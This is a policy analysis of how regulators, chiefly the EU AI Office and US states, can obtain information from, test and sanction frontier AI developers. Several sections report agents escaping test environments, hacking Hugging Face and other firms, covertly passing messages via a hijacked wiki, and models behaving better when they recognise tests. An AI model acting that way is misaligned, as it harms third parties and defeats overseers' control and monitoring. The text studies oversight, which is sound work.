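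A regulator can use requests for information to uncover failed tests, internal warnings and details that a company blacked out of its public reports. In 2026, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. But a company can't hand over results from a test it never ran. Officials also have to know roughly what to ask for, and a company can answer a badly worded question accurately while revealing little.

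The AI Office can also test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits an evaluation to check a company's compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets software send questions to a model and get answers back. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to run the tests.

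The Act left open how deep this access could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, extends it to model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state as it runs. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. If necessary, the Commission can also require the company to turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

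Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's powers cover anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, including companies based outside Europe, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. US states have no comparable power to demand a model for testing. The federal testing centre made agreements with five major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, when it was still called CAISI, but it relies on their consent.

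On-site inspection would go further. Inspectors could read notebooks, question staff separately and check whether the safety team that a framework describes exists. Articles 91 and 92 don't give the Commission a right to enter a developer's offices, though its power to get access to hosting computers comes close. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets officials enter the premises of very large online platforms, copy records and question staff. America's nuclear regulator permanently stations inspectors at power plants.

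Anthropic has said it will try something similar voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. On-site inspectors could still miss a training run on rented computers in another country, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it chooses.

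### How much access does a test need?

Evaluators who can only send queries to a model see it roughly as customers do. They can measure whether it answers dangerous questions or breaks into a practice network. But filters around the public version may block an ability that the model still has, which a user who gets past the filters can use. Evaluators testing the public version would also have learned little about the OpenAI agent in the Medicare case, which ran without the usual safeguards.

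Deeper technical access lets evaluators switch off the filters, read the model's full reasoning and retrain it briefly to see whether it has been hiding an ability. Some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, which evaluators can sometimes detect by examining or altering the model's internal activity. They can also compare a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with that of the model on sale, to check that the company hasn't given them a safer version.

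Internal documents can show things that no test of a finished model can, such as that a company repeated an evaluation until the model passed, or that managers overruled the safety team. They are also the best source on how the company uses models it hasn't released. For most purposes, a regulator needs some documents and some deeper access to the model. Unlimited queries would be a poor substitute for either, since an evaluator might spend months looking for a weakness that the company's own staff had described in a memo.

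### Trade secrets and theft

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about giving a regulator copies of their models. A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the developer cannot take it back. Government systems can be breached, as in 2015, when the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A regulator with copies of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

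Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's computers, so that the weights never leave. The July regulation does not require this, but it allows access to the company's hosting infrastructure. The Commission must also assess an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The Commission's power to turn off logging is harder to reconcile with security, because a company uses the same logs to detect intruders. Keeping the logs and giving them to a separate official would be safer, because the company couldn't study the test questions but investigators could still trace a theft.

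Ideas are harder to protect. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models efficiently will still know it after leaving. This knowledge is valuable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

The regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an expert had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and it binds experts to professional secrecy. It does not restrict where they work afterwards. The Commission could add a waiting period before experts join a competitor, but this would deter some of the few people who can do the work.

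Secrecy can also prevent the public from checking an evaluator's conclusions. The evaluation organisation METR spent time inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

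This seems a reasonable minimum for official evaluations, because the regulator sees everything and readers learn how much they have to take on trust. But a company shouldn't have the final say on what is secret. SB 53 lets the developer make the initial decision. In EU proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, and can reject the claim if the company doesn't.

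### Which developers does the law reach?

These powers help only if the law covers the company and the model. Legislators have mostly based coverage on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that regulators adopted this measure when developers kept getting more capable models from larger training runs. The measure is also practical because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

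Training compute has since become a less reliable measure. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, took 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also improve models by training them to reason, generating artificial training data, and training one model on the outputs of another (distillation). Regulators often don't count some of the compute these methods use.

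On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic and the two states therefore appear to count much the same things, and most of these models fall below the 10^26 threshold.

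Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. A reply to backslashN's post notes that the disclosure does not rule out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more computation. But most of the duties in both laws apply only to individual frontier models. Neither law would require a transparency report for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is. If that model caused a critical safety incident, SB 53 would only encourage Anthropic to report the incident. And if a company never trained a model above the threshold, neither law would apply to it, even if it had $50 billion in revenue.

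Neither state's definition mentions the computing used to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to generate data and 8 × 10^25 to train a model on it. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but on a narrow reading of the laws, only the training operations count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered costly models distilled from a frontier model, but the final law does not.

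EU rules would cover both of these examples. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and its recitals include the generation of artificial data in the count. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it, which is one reason for the panel's alerts. But a lower threshold covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028. At the higher figure, each of the 36 people in the AI Office's safety unit would have to supervise more than eight models, although some will be obsolete by then.

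Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies have audited accounts, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing on sale yet would avoid the heavier duties in both states.

Capability is the measure closest to what governments care about, but officials often have to test a model before they know whether the law covers it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss abilities a model gains later in training.

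A better rule would use compute and revenue to identify companies, then apply the duties to all of a covered company's most capable models. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already covers every general-purpose model of a frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill also covered models below the compute threshold, but lawmakers removed those models to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

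### Checking the numbers

Whatever the threshold, a regulator usually learns a model's training compute from the company that trained it. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so an outsider using them might have concluded that California's rules covered models that were exempt. Wrongly concluding that a model is exempt would be worse, and officials without access to the company's records would have trouble detecting that mistake. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can then request the technical documentation, which the provider also writes and which must state the compute used.

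In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more demanding system. Each company would log every job it runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used, the model and the data. It would then publish how much of its computing goes to improving capabilities and how much to other work. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a regulator could use the same logs to check a declared training run. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

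That would be a big improvement, but 6% of a large company's computing is a lot. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second. Over a year they would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations. 6% of that is nearly 2 × 10^26, enough to hide a training run almost twice the size of California's 10^26 threshold.

A regulator would therefore need to compare the developer's logs with records that the developer doesn't control, such as chip sales, electricity use and invoices from cloud companies. A false figure would then go undetected only if it matched all of these records and no employee who knew the real figure came forward. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires these comparisons, but SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

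## What can a regulator do to a developer that breaks the rules?

If a regulator catches a developer understating its training compute, the mildest response is guidance on how to count it, in case the company misread the rule. The regulator can then issue a formal warning, followed by an order to correct the figures and carry out the duties the company skipped. If that fails, it can fine the company, limit who can buy or use the model, or order the model off the market. Where the law requires a licence, the regulator can also refuse or revoke it, which bars the company from training or selling frontier models.

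The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew steps like these as a pyramid in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Persuasion forms the wide base, where they want regulators to settle most cases. It costs little, and many companies comply once they understand a rule, because their managers want to behave well or care about the company's reputation. A regulator that punishes first loses this goodwill, and companies start hiding information and contesting every point. If a company ignores a mild step, the regulator moves up to the next one, then moves back down when the company cooperates.

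A warning works only if the company expects something worse to follow, so the regulator's harshest penalty has to be severe, but also one it would be willing to use. If its only penalty is to shut a company down, it will hardly ever do so, because customers and workers would suffer too, and the company knows this. Intermediate penalties make the threat believable. The SEC's supervisors watched Bear Stearns exceed its own limits on mortgages and never went beyond the mildest measures.

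The theory suits frontier AI in one respect, because a regulator will deal with the same few developers repeatedly. But escalating step by step takes time, and a model may be obsolete before the regulator is halfway through the steps. A friendly letter is also too weak a first response to some breaches, such as releasing a model the company knows can help someone build a biological weapon. American state law, meanwhile, lacks most of the steps. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty but gives no official the power to order a fix or suspend a model.

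### From a request to a fine in the EU

In the EU, *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measure from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can ask for steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

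The first kind of measure oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect a model from theft. The Commission may therefore have to evaluate a model before it can make the company improve its security. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission takes a model off the market, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

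Before requesting anything, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter, which is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The Act also gives the company procedural rights borrowed from the EU's general law on product safety checks, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). Under that law, companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority decides.

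The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in breaking the Act's rules, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure under Article 93 or refusing access to a model.

Under rules it adopted in July 2026, the European Commission first opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's trade secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers and experts may see the rest of the file, and they can't show it to the company. The Commission then either closes the case or imposes a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice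 can cancel, reduce or increase. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks a binding promise or turns out to have misled it.

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the enforcement powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

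### When a fine is worth paying

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed punishment as a price. On this view, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

A developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion in the EU. If the chance of detection is 20%, its expected loss per breach is at most $300 million, or a little over two days' sales, and any breach that earns more than that is worth the risk. In California or New York, where the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the expected loss at the same odds is $200,000, or about two minutes' sales.

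At a 20% chance of detection, a fine has to be more than five times the gain to deter a breach. A government can raise the fine or hire better investigators. If they raised the chance of detection to 60%, the expected cost of a breach in the EU would triple to $900 million without any change in the law. Better detection would do little to make the $1 million fine a stronger deterrent, because even certain punishment would only deter breaches that earn less than $1 million.

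The EU's cap is also weak for developers that are growing quickly or have low turnover. Because it is based on the preceding year's turnover, a developer whose turnover has jumped from $10 billion to $50 billion faces a maximum fine of $300 million rather than $1.5 billion. A laboratory with less than €500 million in turnover can't be fined more than €15 million.

A company that breaks the rules can lose business as well as pay fines. A hospital or a bank may drop a supplier after an official finding against it, and a government may stop giving it contracts. Customers probably react most strongly to breaches that hurt them, and less when a company's agents hack a stranger. Executives may also fear a personal judgment, which, unlike a fine on the company, might come out of their own money. Florida's case against OpenAI names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and the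 state's Attorney General says Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies. Tech Justice Law, which tracks court cases, lists private suits that name Altman and the two founders of the chatbot company Character AI.

The expected penalty also rises for repeat breaches. A company that has been caught once can expect closer attention, which raises p, and New York triples the maximum penalty for later violations. But Becker's condition assumes that somebody at the company does the calculation. A fine may not prevent a breach that happens because two teams each thought the other was watching the logs.

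### Slow cases and unpaid fines

The AI Act's fines are too new to have a track record, but Europe has years of experience fining technology companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles many of the biggest cases because large American companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The European Commission enforces competition law and two newer laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

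| Company | Law | Opened | Fined | Time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (shopping search) | Competition law | November 2010 | June 2017 | 6 years 7 months | €2.42 billion |
| LinkedIn | GDPR, Ireland | August 2018 | October 2024 | 6 years 2 months | €310 million |
| WhatsApp | GDPR, Ireland | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months | €225 million |
| Meta (data transfers) | GDPR, Ireland | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months | €1.2 billion |
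| X | Digital Services Act | December 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years | €120 million |
| Apple | Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | 1 year 1 month | €500 million |

These are prominent cases that ended in a fine, so they are weak evidence about the typical complaint. But even the fastest took longer than the gap between two generations of AI models. Delay also makes a fine cheaper. If a company expects to pay in three years and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the $300 million in the earlier example is worth about $225 million today.

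By early 2026 the Irish commission had collected roughly €20 million, or about 0.5%, of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020. The companies may still have to pay most of the rest, because under Irish law a fine isn't due until a court confirms it, and they have appealed against the largest ones. AI developers probably won't be able to delay payment so easily. In competition cases, a company that appeals against a European Commission fine has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. For the AI Act, slow enforcement looks like a bigger problem than unpaid fines.

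A temporary restriction can work much faster than a fine. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The authority didn't fine OpenAI until December 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty that the company said it would appeal.

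The European Commission's July 2026 rules give it a similar power. If a risk of serious damage makes a case urgent, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, as long as the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. A mistaken ban could lose a company customers to its rivals within weeks, and it may never get them back. American officials have also moved quickly against a model. A mid-June briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), includes both the launch of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its "federal suspension" in the same month's news.

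### Should developers need a licence?

All of these sanctions come after a breach. With a licence, the company has to show that it meets the conditions before it may act. Governments already license nuclear plants, medicines and airliners this way. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that he would support an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a licence. New York's disclosure statement is closer to a licence, but the state doesn't have to approve the company's safety first.

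A government could require the licence before training or before release. Before training there is no model to test, so officials would have to assess the company instead. They could check whether it protects its weights from theft, whether its test environments are cut off from the internet, and who can stop a training run that goes wrong. Before release they could test the model itself.

Supporters of licensing can point to Becker's condition. Fines depend on the regulator finding out about a violation, but a company that needs a licence has to come forward. Fines also do little about irreversible harm. Once a company has published a model's weights, a recall won't bring back the copies. Licensing also supplies the top step of the pyramid, which is the threat of revoking the licence.

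Opponents worry that licensing would protect the companies that already have licences. A large developer can afford a department to handle the paperwork and a start-up can't, which is one reason Altman's support for licensing made people suspicious. Supporters reply that regulators could require licences only for the largest training runs, which cost so much that applying would add little to the total. That seems right as long as the threshold stays high. But, as with SB 53, a threshold high enough to spare small companies could also miss dangerous models.

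Delay is a stronger objection to licensing. If a release licence took five evaluators three months, the 36 people in the AI Office's safety unit could review fewer than 30 models a year, with nobody left to investigate anything. Parliament could set a deadline after which a model counts as approved, but an overworked office would then approve models it hadn't finished reviewing. More staff would help, as would reviewing only models that differ substantially from ones the office already knows, though someone would still have to decide which those are.

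A licence can also give false comfort if the tests are weak. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the technical work to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Tests of AI models are less mature than tests of aircraft. Supporters of licensing answer that a regulator relies on the same tests when it decides whether to fine a company or recall a model. They add that a regulator can attach conditions to a licence, such as limiting the first release to a few hundred customers.

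China offers some evidence that requiring approval before release doesn't have to stop an industry. Providers of many public generative AI services there have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Officials have cleared hundreds of services, and Chinese companies make some of the best downloadable models in the world. But the assessments largely cover political and other forbidden content, so they provide little evidence about whether officials can recognise a model that would help with a cyberattack. They also show how a government can use a licence to control what people read.

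The case for a licence is strongest when it is required before training and applies to a handful of companies. Inspectors know how to check locks, networks and emergency procedures, and can do so without predicting what a model will be able to do. A licence to release a model depends on tests that few governments can run well today. Such a licence would make more sense for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where officials have some idea what to look for.

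### Taking developers to court

Even without an AI regulator, state attorneys general can sue a developer under consumer protection laws that are decades old. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that at least eight states did so in October 2026, accusing OpenAI of hurting children, deceiving adults and letting loose agents that hacked other companies. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and was reviewing its misaligned models.

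California followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), so the state relied instead on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI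 For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. But the state also accuses the company of misleading its users, and if the court counted one violation for each of ten million users, the maximum would be $25 billion, far above the EU's cap. A judge would be unlikely to go that high, but nobody can predict the penalty within that range, and the uncertainty may itself deter developers from breaking the rules.

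A state can also start a lawsuit quickly. California formally demanded evidence from OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI had answered with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. A lawsuit gives the state another way to get the documents, because a judge can order a company to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing.

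Lawsuits under general law can take years to resolve. California counties and cities sued paint makers over lead paint in 2000, also for public nuisance, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Meta's case went faster. Dozens of states sued it in October 2023 over harm to young people, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. General law can therefore produce both a large payment and a change in the product. But the measures bind only Meta, and the Associated Press notes that the company then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

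Private groups have gone further than any attorney general. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits say the companies break the Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers.

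Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimating a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that can't insure against a loss probably can't pay for it either, which undermines the argument for relying on damages after the fact.

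The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs has some chance of succeeding.

The remedy will be much harder to win. An executive's warning about the future doesn't prove that the company is breaking the law now. Even if the judge found a violation, an order to pause development has to be clear enough for the companies to follow, so the court would need to say what counts as a new model, whether a security fix to an old one is allowed and when development may resume. It would then have to supervise compliance without a technical staff of its own. A judge who finds a breach could more easily order something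 narrower, such as cutting test environments off from the internet until an outside expert has checked them.

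## Do current powers reach models that have not been released?

The European Commission can, without going to a judge, require a developer to fix its test environments, but only if the AI Act covers the tests. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and the Commission's first enforcement case may depend on the answer.

### The first case, from July to December

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that Claude models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with both developers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that, on the same day, a Commission official said both developers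 had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

The Commission's powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Trade accounts differ on the day, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

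These requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in October. They asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and about external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

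In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on the incidents and their response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

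### What the companies told the Commission, and what they left out

OpenAI volunteered both access and information. In May, a Commission spokesperson said that the company had offered access to its technology, while talks with Anthropic had not got that far, KFGO reports. In late August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach, admitting that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team had noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

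OpenAI's formal reporting was patchier. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had not filed an incident report about a separate escape in May, which affected the software library RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

OpenAI filed a report about a disused German wiki, which its agents had taken over and used for two months to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, although Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that it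 is hard to say which deadline applied, if any, because nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught.

### Two readings of the AI Act

The argument that the Act doesn't cover these tests starts with Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A cybersecurity test of an unreleased model fits those words well. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a developer's duties apply once its model is on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori calls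 the Act "product legislation". The exemption is also sensible because governments want developers to look for dangerous abilities early, and a company that risked a fine for what happened in a test might run fewer tests.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Two recitals call for risk and security measures throughout the model's lifecycle, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Commission told Soares that these duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act also counts loss of control as a systemic risk, so it would be odd to exempt the months of development, when a company understands its model least.

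As a compromise, the duties could begin when a company releases a model but also cover how it developed the model, including anything that went wrong in testing. A developer would have to account for earlier escapes when it released the model, but would have no duties to the Commission if it never released it.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned pilot better than an agent that escapes and hacks a real company, even though the agent is acting in the real world.

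The other exemption, Article 2(6), applies to models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that it is narrow. He compares it with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it, but not one that a company uses to improve its next product.

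Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and EU privacy law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. Still, a company that wants to use a general-purpose model for many kinds of work will struggle to show that science is its sole purpose. Article 2(8) is therefore the better defence for OpenAI and Anthropic.

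### A model that nobody ever sells

Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch, and during testing it breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer then deletes the model without ever having offered it to customers. This is close to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never put on the market.

On the narrow reading, the developer has broken no duty under the AI Act, though laws against hacking may still apply. The broad reading works only if the model can be treated as being on the market. Pistillo points to a recital under which a model counts as on the market when a company builds its own model into an AI system and puts that system into service. Developers usually have to build a model into a system, with tools and permissions, before their staff can do much with it. If that is enough for the model to count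 as on the market, the Act covers most internal use of powerful models.

The argument has two weak points in this example. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use, and a test of what a model can do looks more like the testing that Article 2(8) exempts. The Act also refers to use in the EU, so a test that American staff ran on American computers might not qualify, even if the victim were European. The Commission would have a better case if the developer's staff in Dublin had been using the model for their ordinary work.

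The narrow reading therefore seems stronger for a model that a company only tests, and the broad reading seems stronger for one that its European staff use every day. The Medicare breach in Australia, in which an OpenAI agent was doing research for the company, looks more like ordinary use than the Hugging Face incident does. But neither the Medicare breach nor its victim was obviously in the EU.

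Even if the Commission won the argument, its toughest sanctions would not help much, because taking a model off the market has no effect if it was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can also say they have shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators spell out what safety measures they could require, such as limiting internet access until a company has fixed the problem. A fine would still hurt the company, whatever had happened to the model.

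### A new version of a model already on sale

Suppose the company sells a model in Europe, trains it further and tests the new version, which then escapes. The Commission's position is much stronger here. Its guidelines treat any later development by the original developer on the same large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, never as a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The new version therefore counts as a model already on the market, so Article 2(8) no longer exempts the tests.

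The company could reply that customers have never had access to the new version, which may be much more capable than the old one. It could also point out that the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and that the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. But accepting the first argument would make every update a new model until its release, so a company could do nearly all its risky work outside the Act while selling a slightly older version.

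Under the guidelines, a new pre-training run produces a new model, so the Commission would have to rely again on the weaker arguments for covering unreleased models. If two models were equally dangerous, the law might cover only the one built on the older pre-training run. Few developers would pay for a new run just to avoid the rules, but they start new ones anyway to make better models.

### Grounds that avoid the hardest question

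Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on this basis would directly test the research exemption. The Commission may have safer options, because OpenAI and Anthropic also have duties for the models they sell in the EU.

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic* identifies one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes the other as unreleased. If Sol was on sale in Europe at the time, the Commission can investigate its role in the breach without proving anything about the other model. The agents also gained high-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Article 55 requires developers to secure the infrastructure of their systemic-risk models. If the same systems held models on sale, OpenAI may have failed to protect them, whether or not the model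 that got in had been released.

Legal opinion is divided even on whether incidents must be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues, against Küsters, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though he thinks future incidents may not be.

OpenAI could object that the breach happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission would answer that Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It would also have to prove intent or negligence to impose a fine. The June decision to let the test continue would help prove this, although OpenAI says it was only "with the benefit of hindsight" that some signals could have led to an earlier response.

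### The demand for full enforcement

In an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that the signatories also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves, including their computing use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

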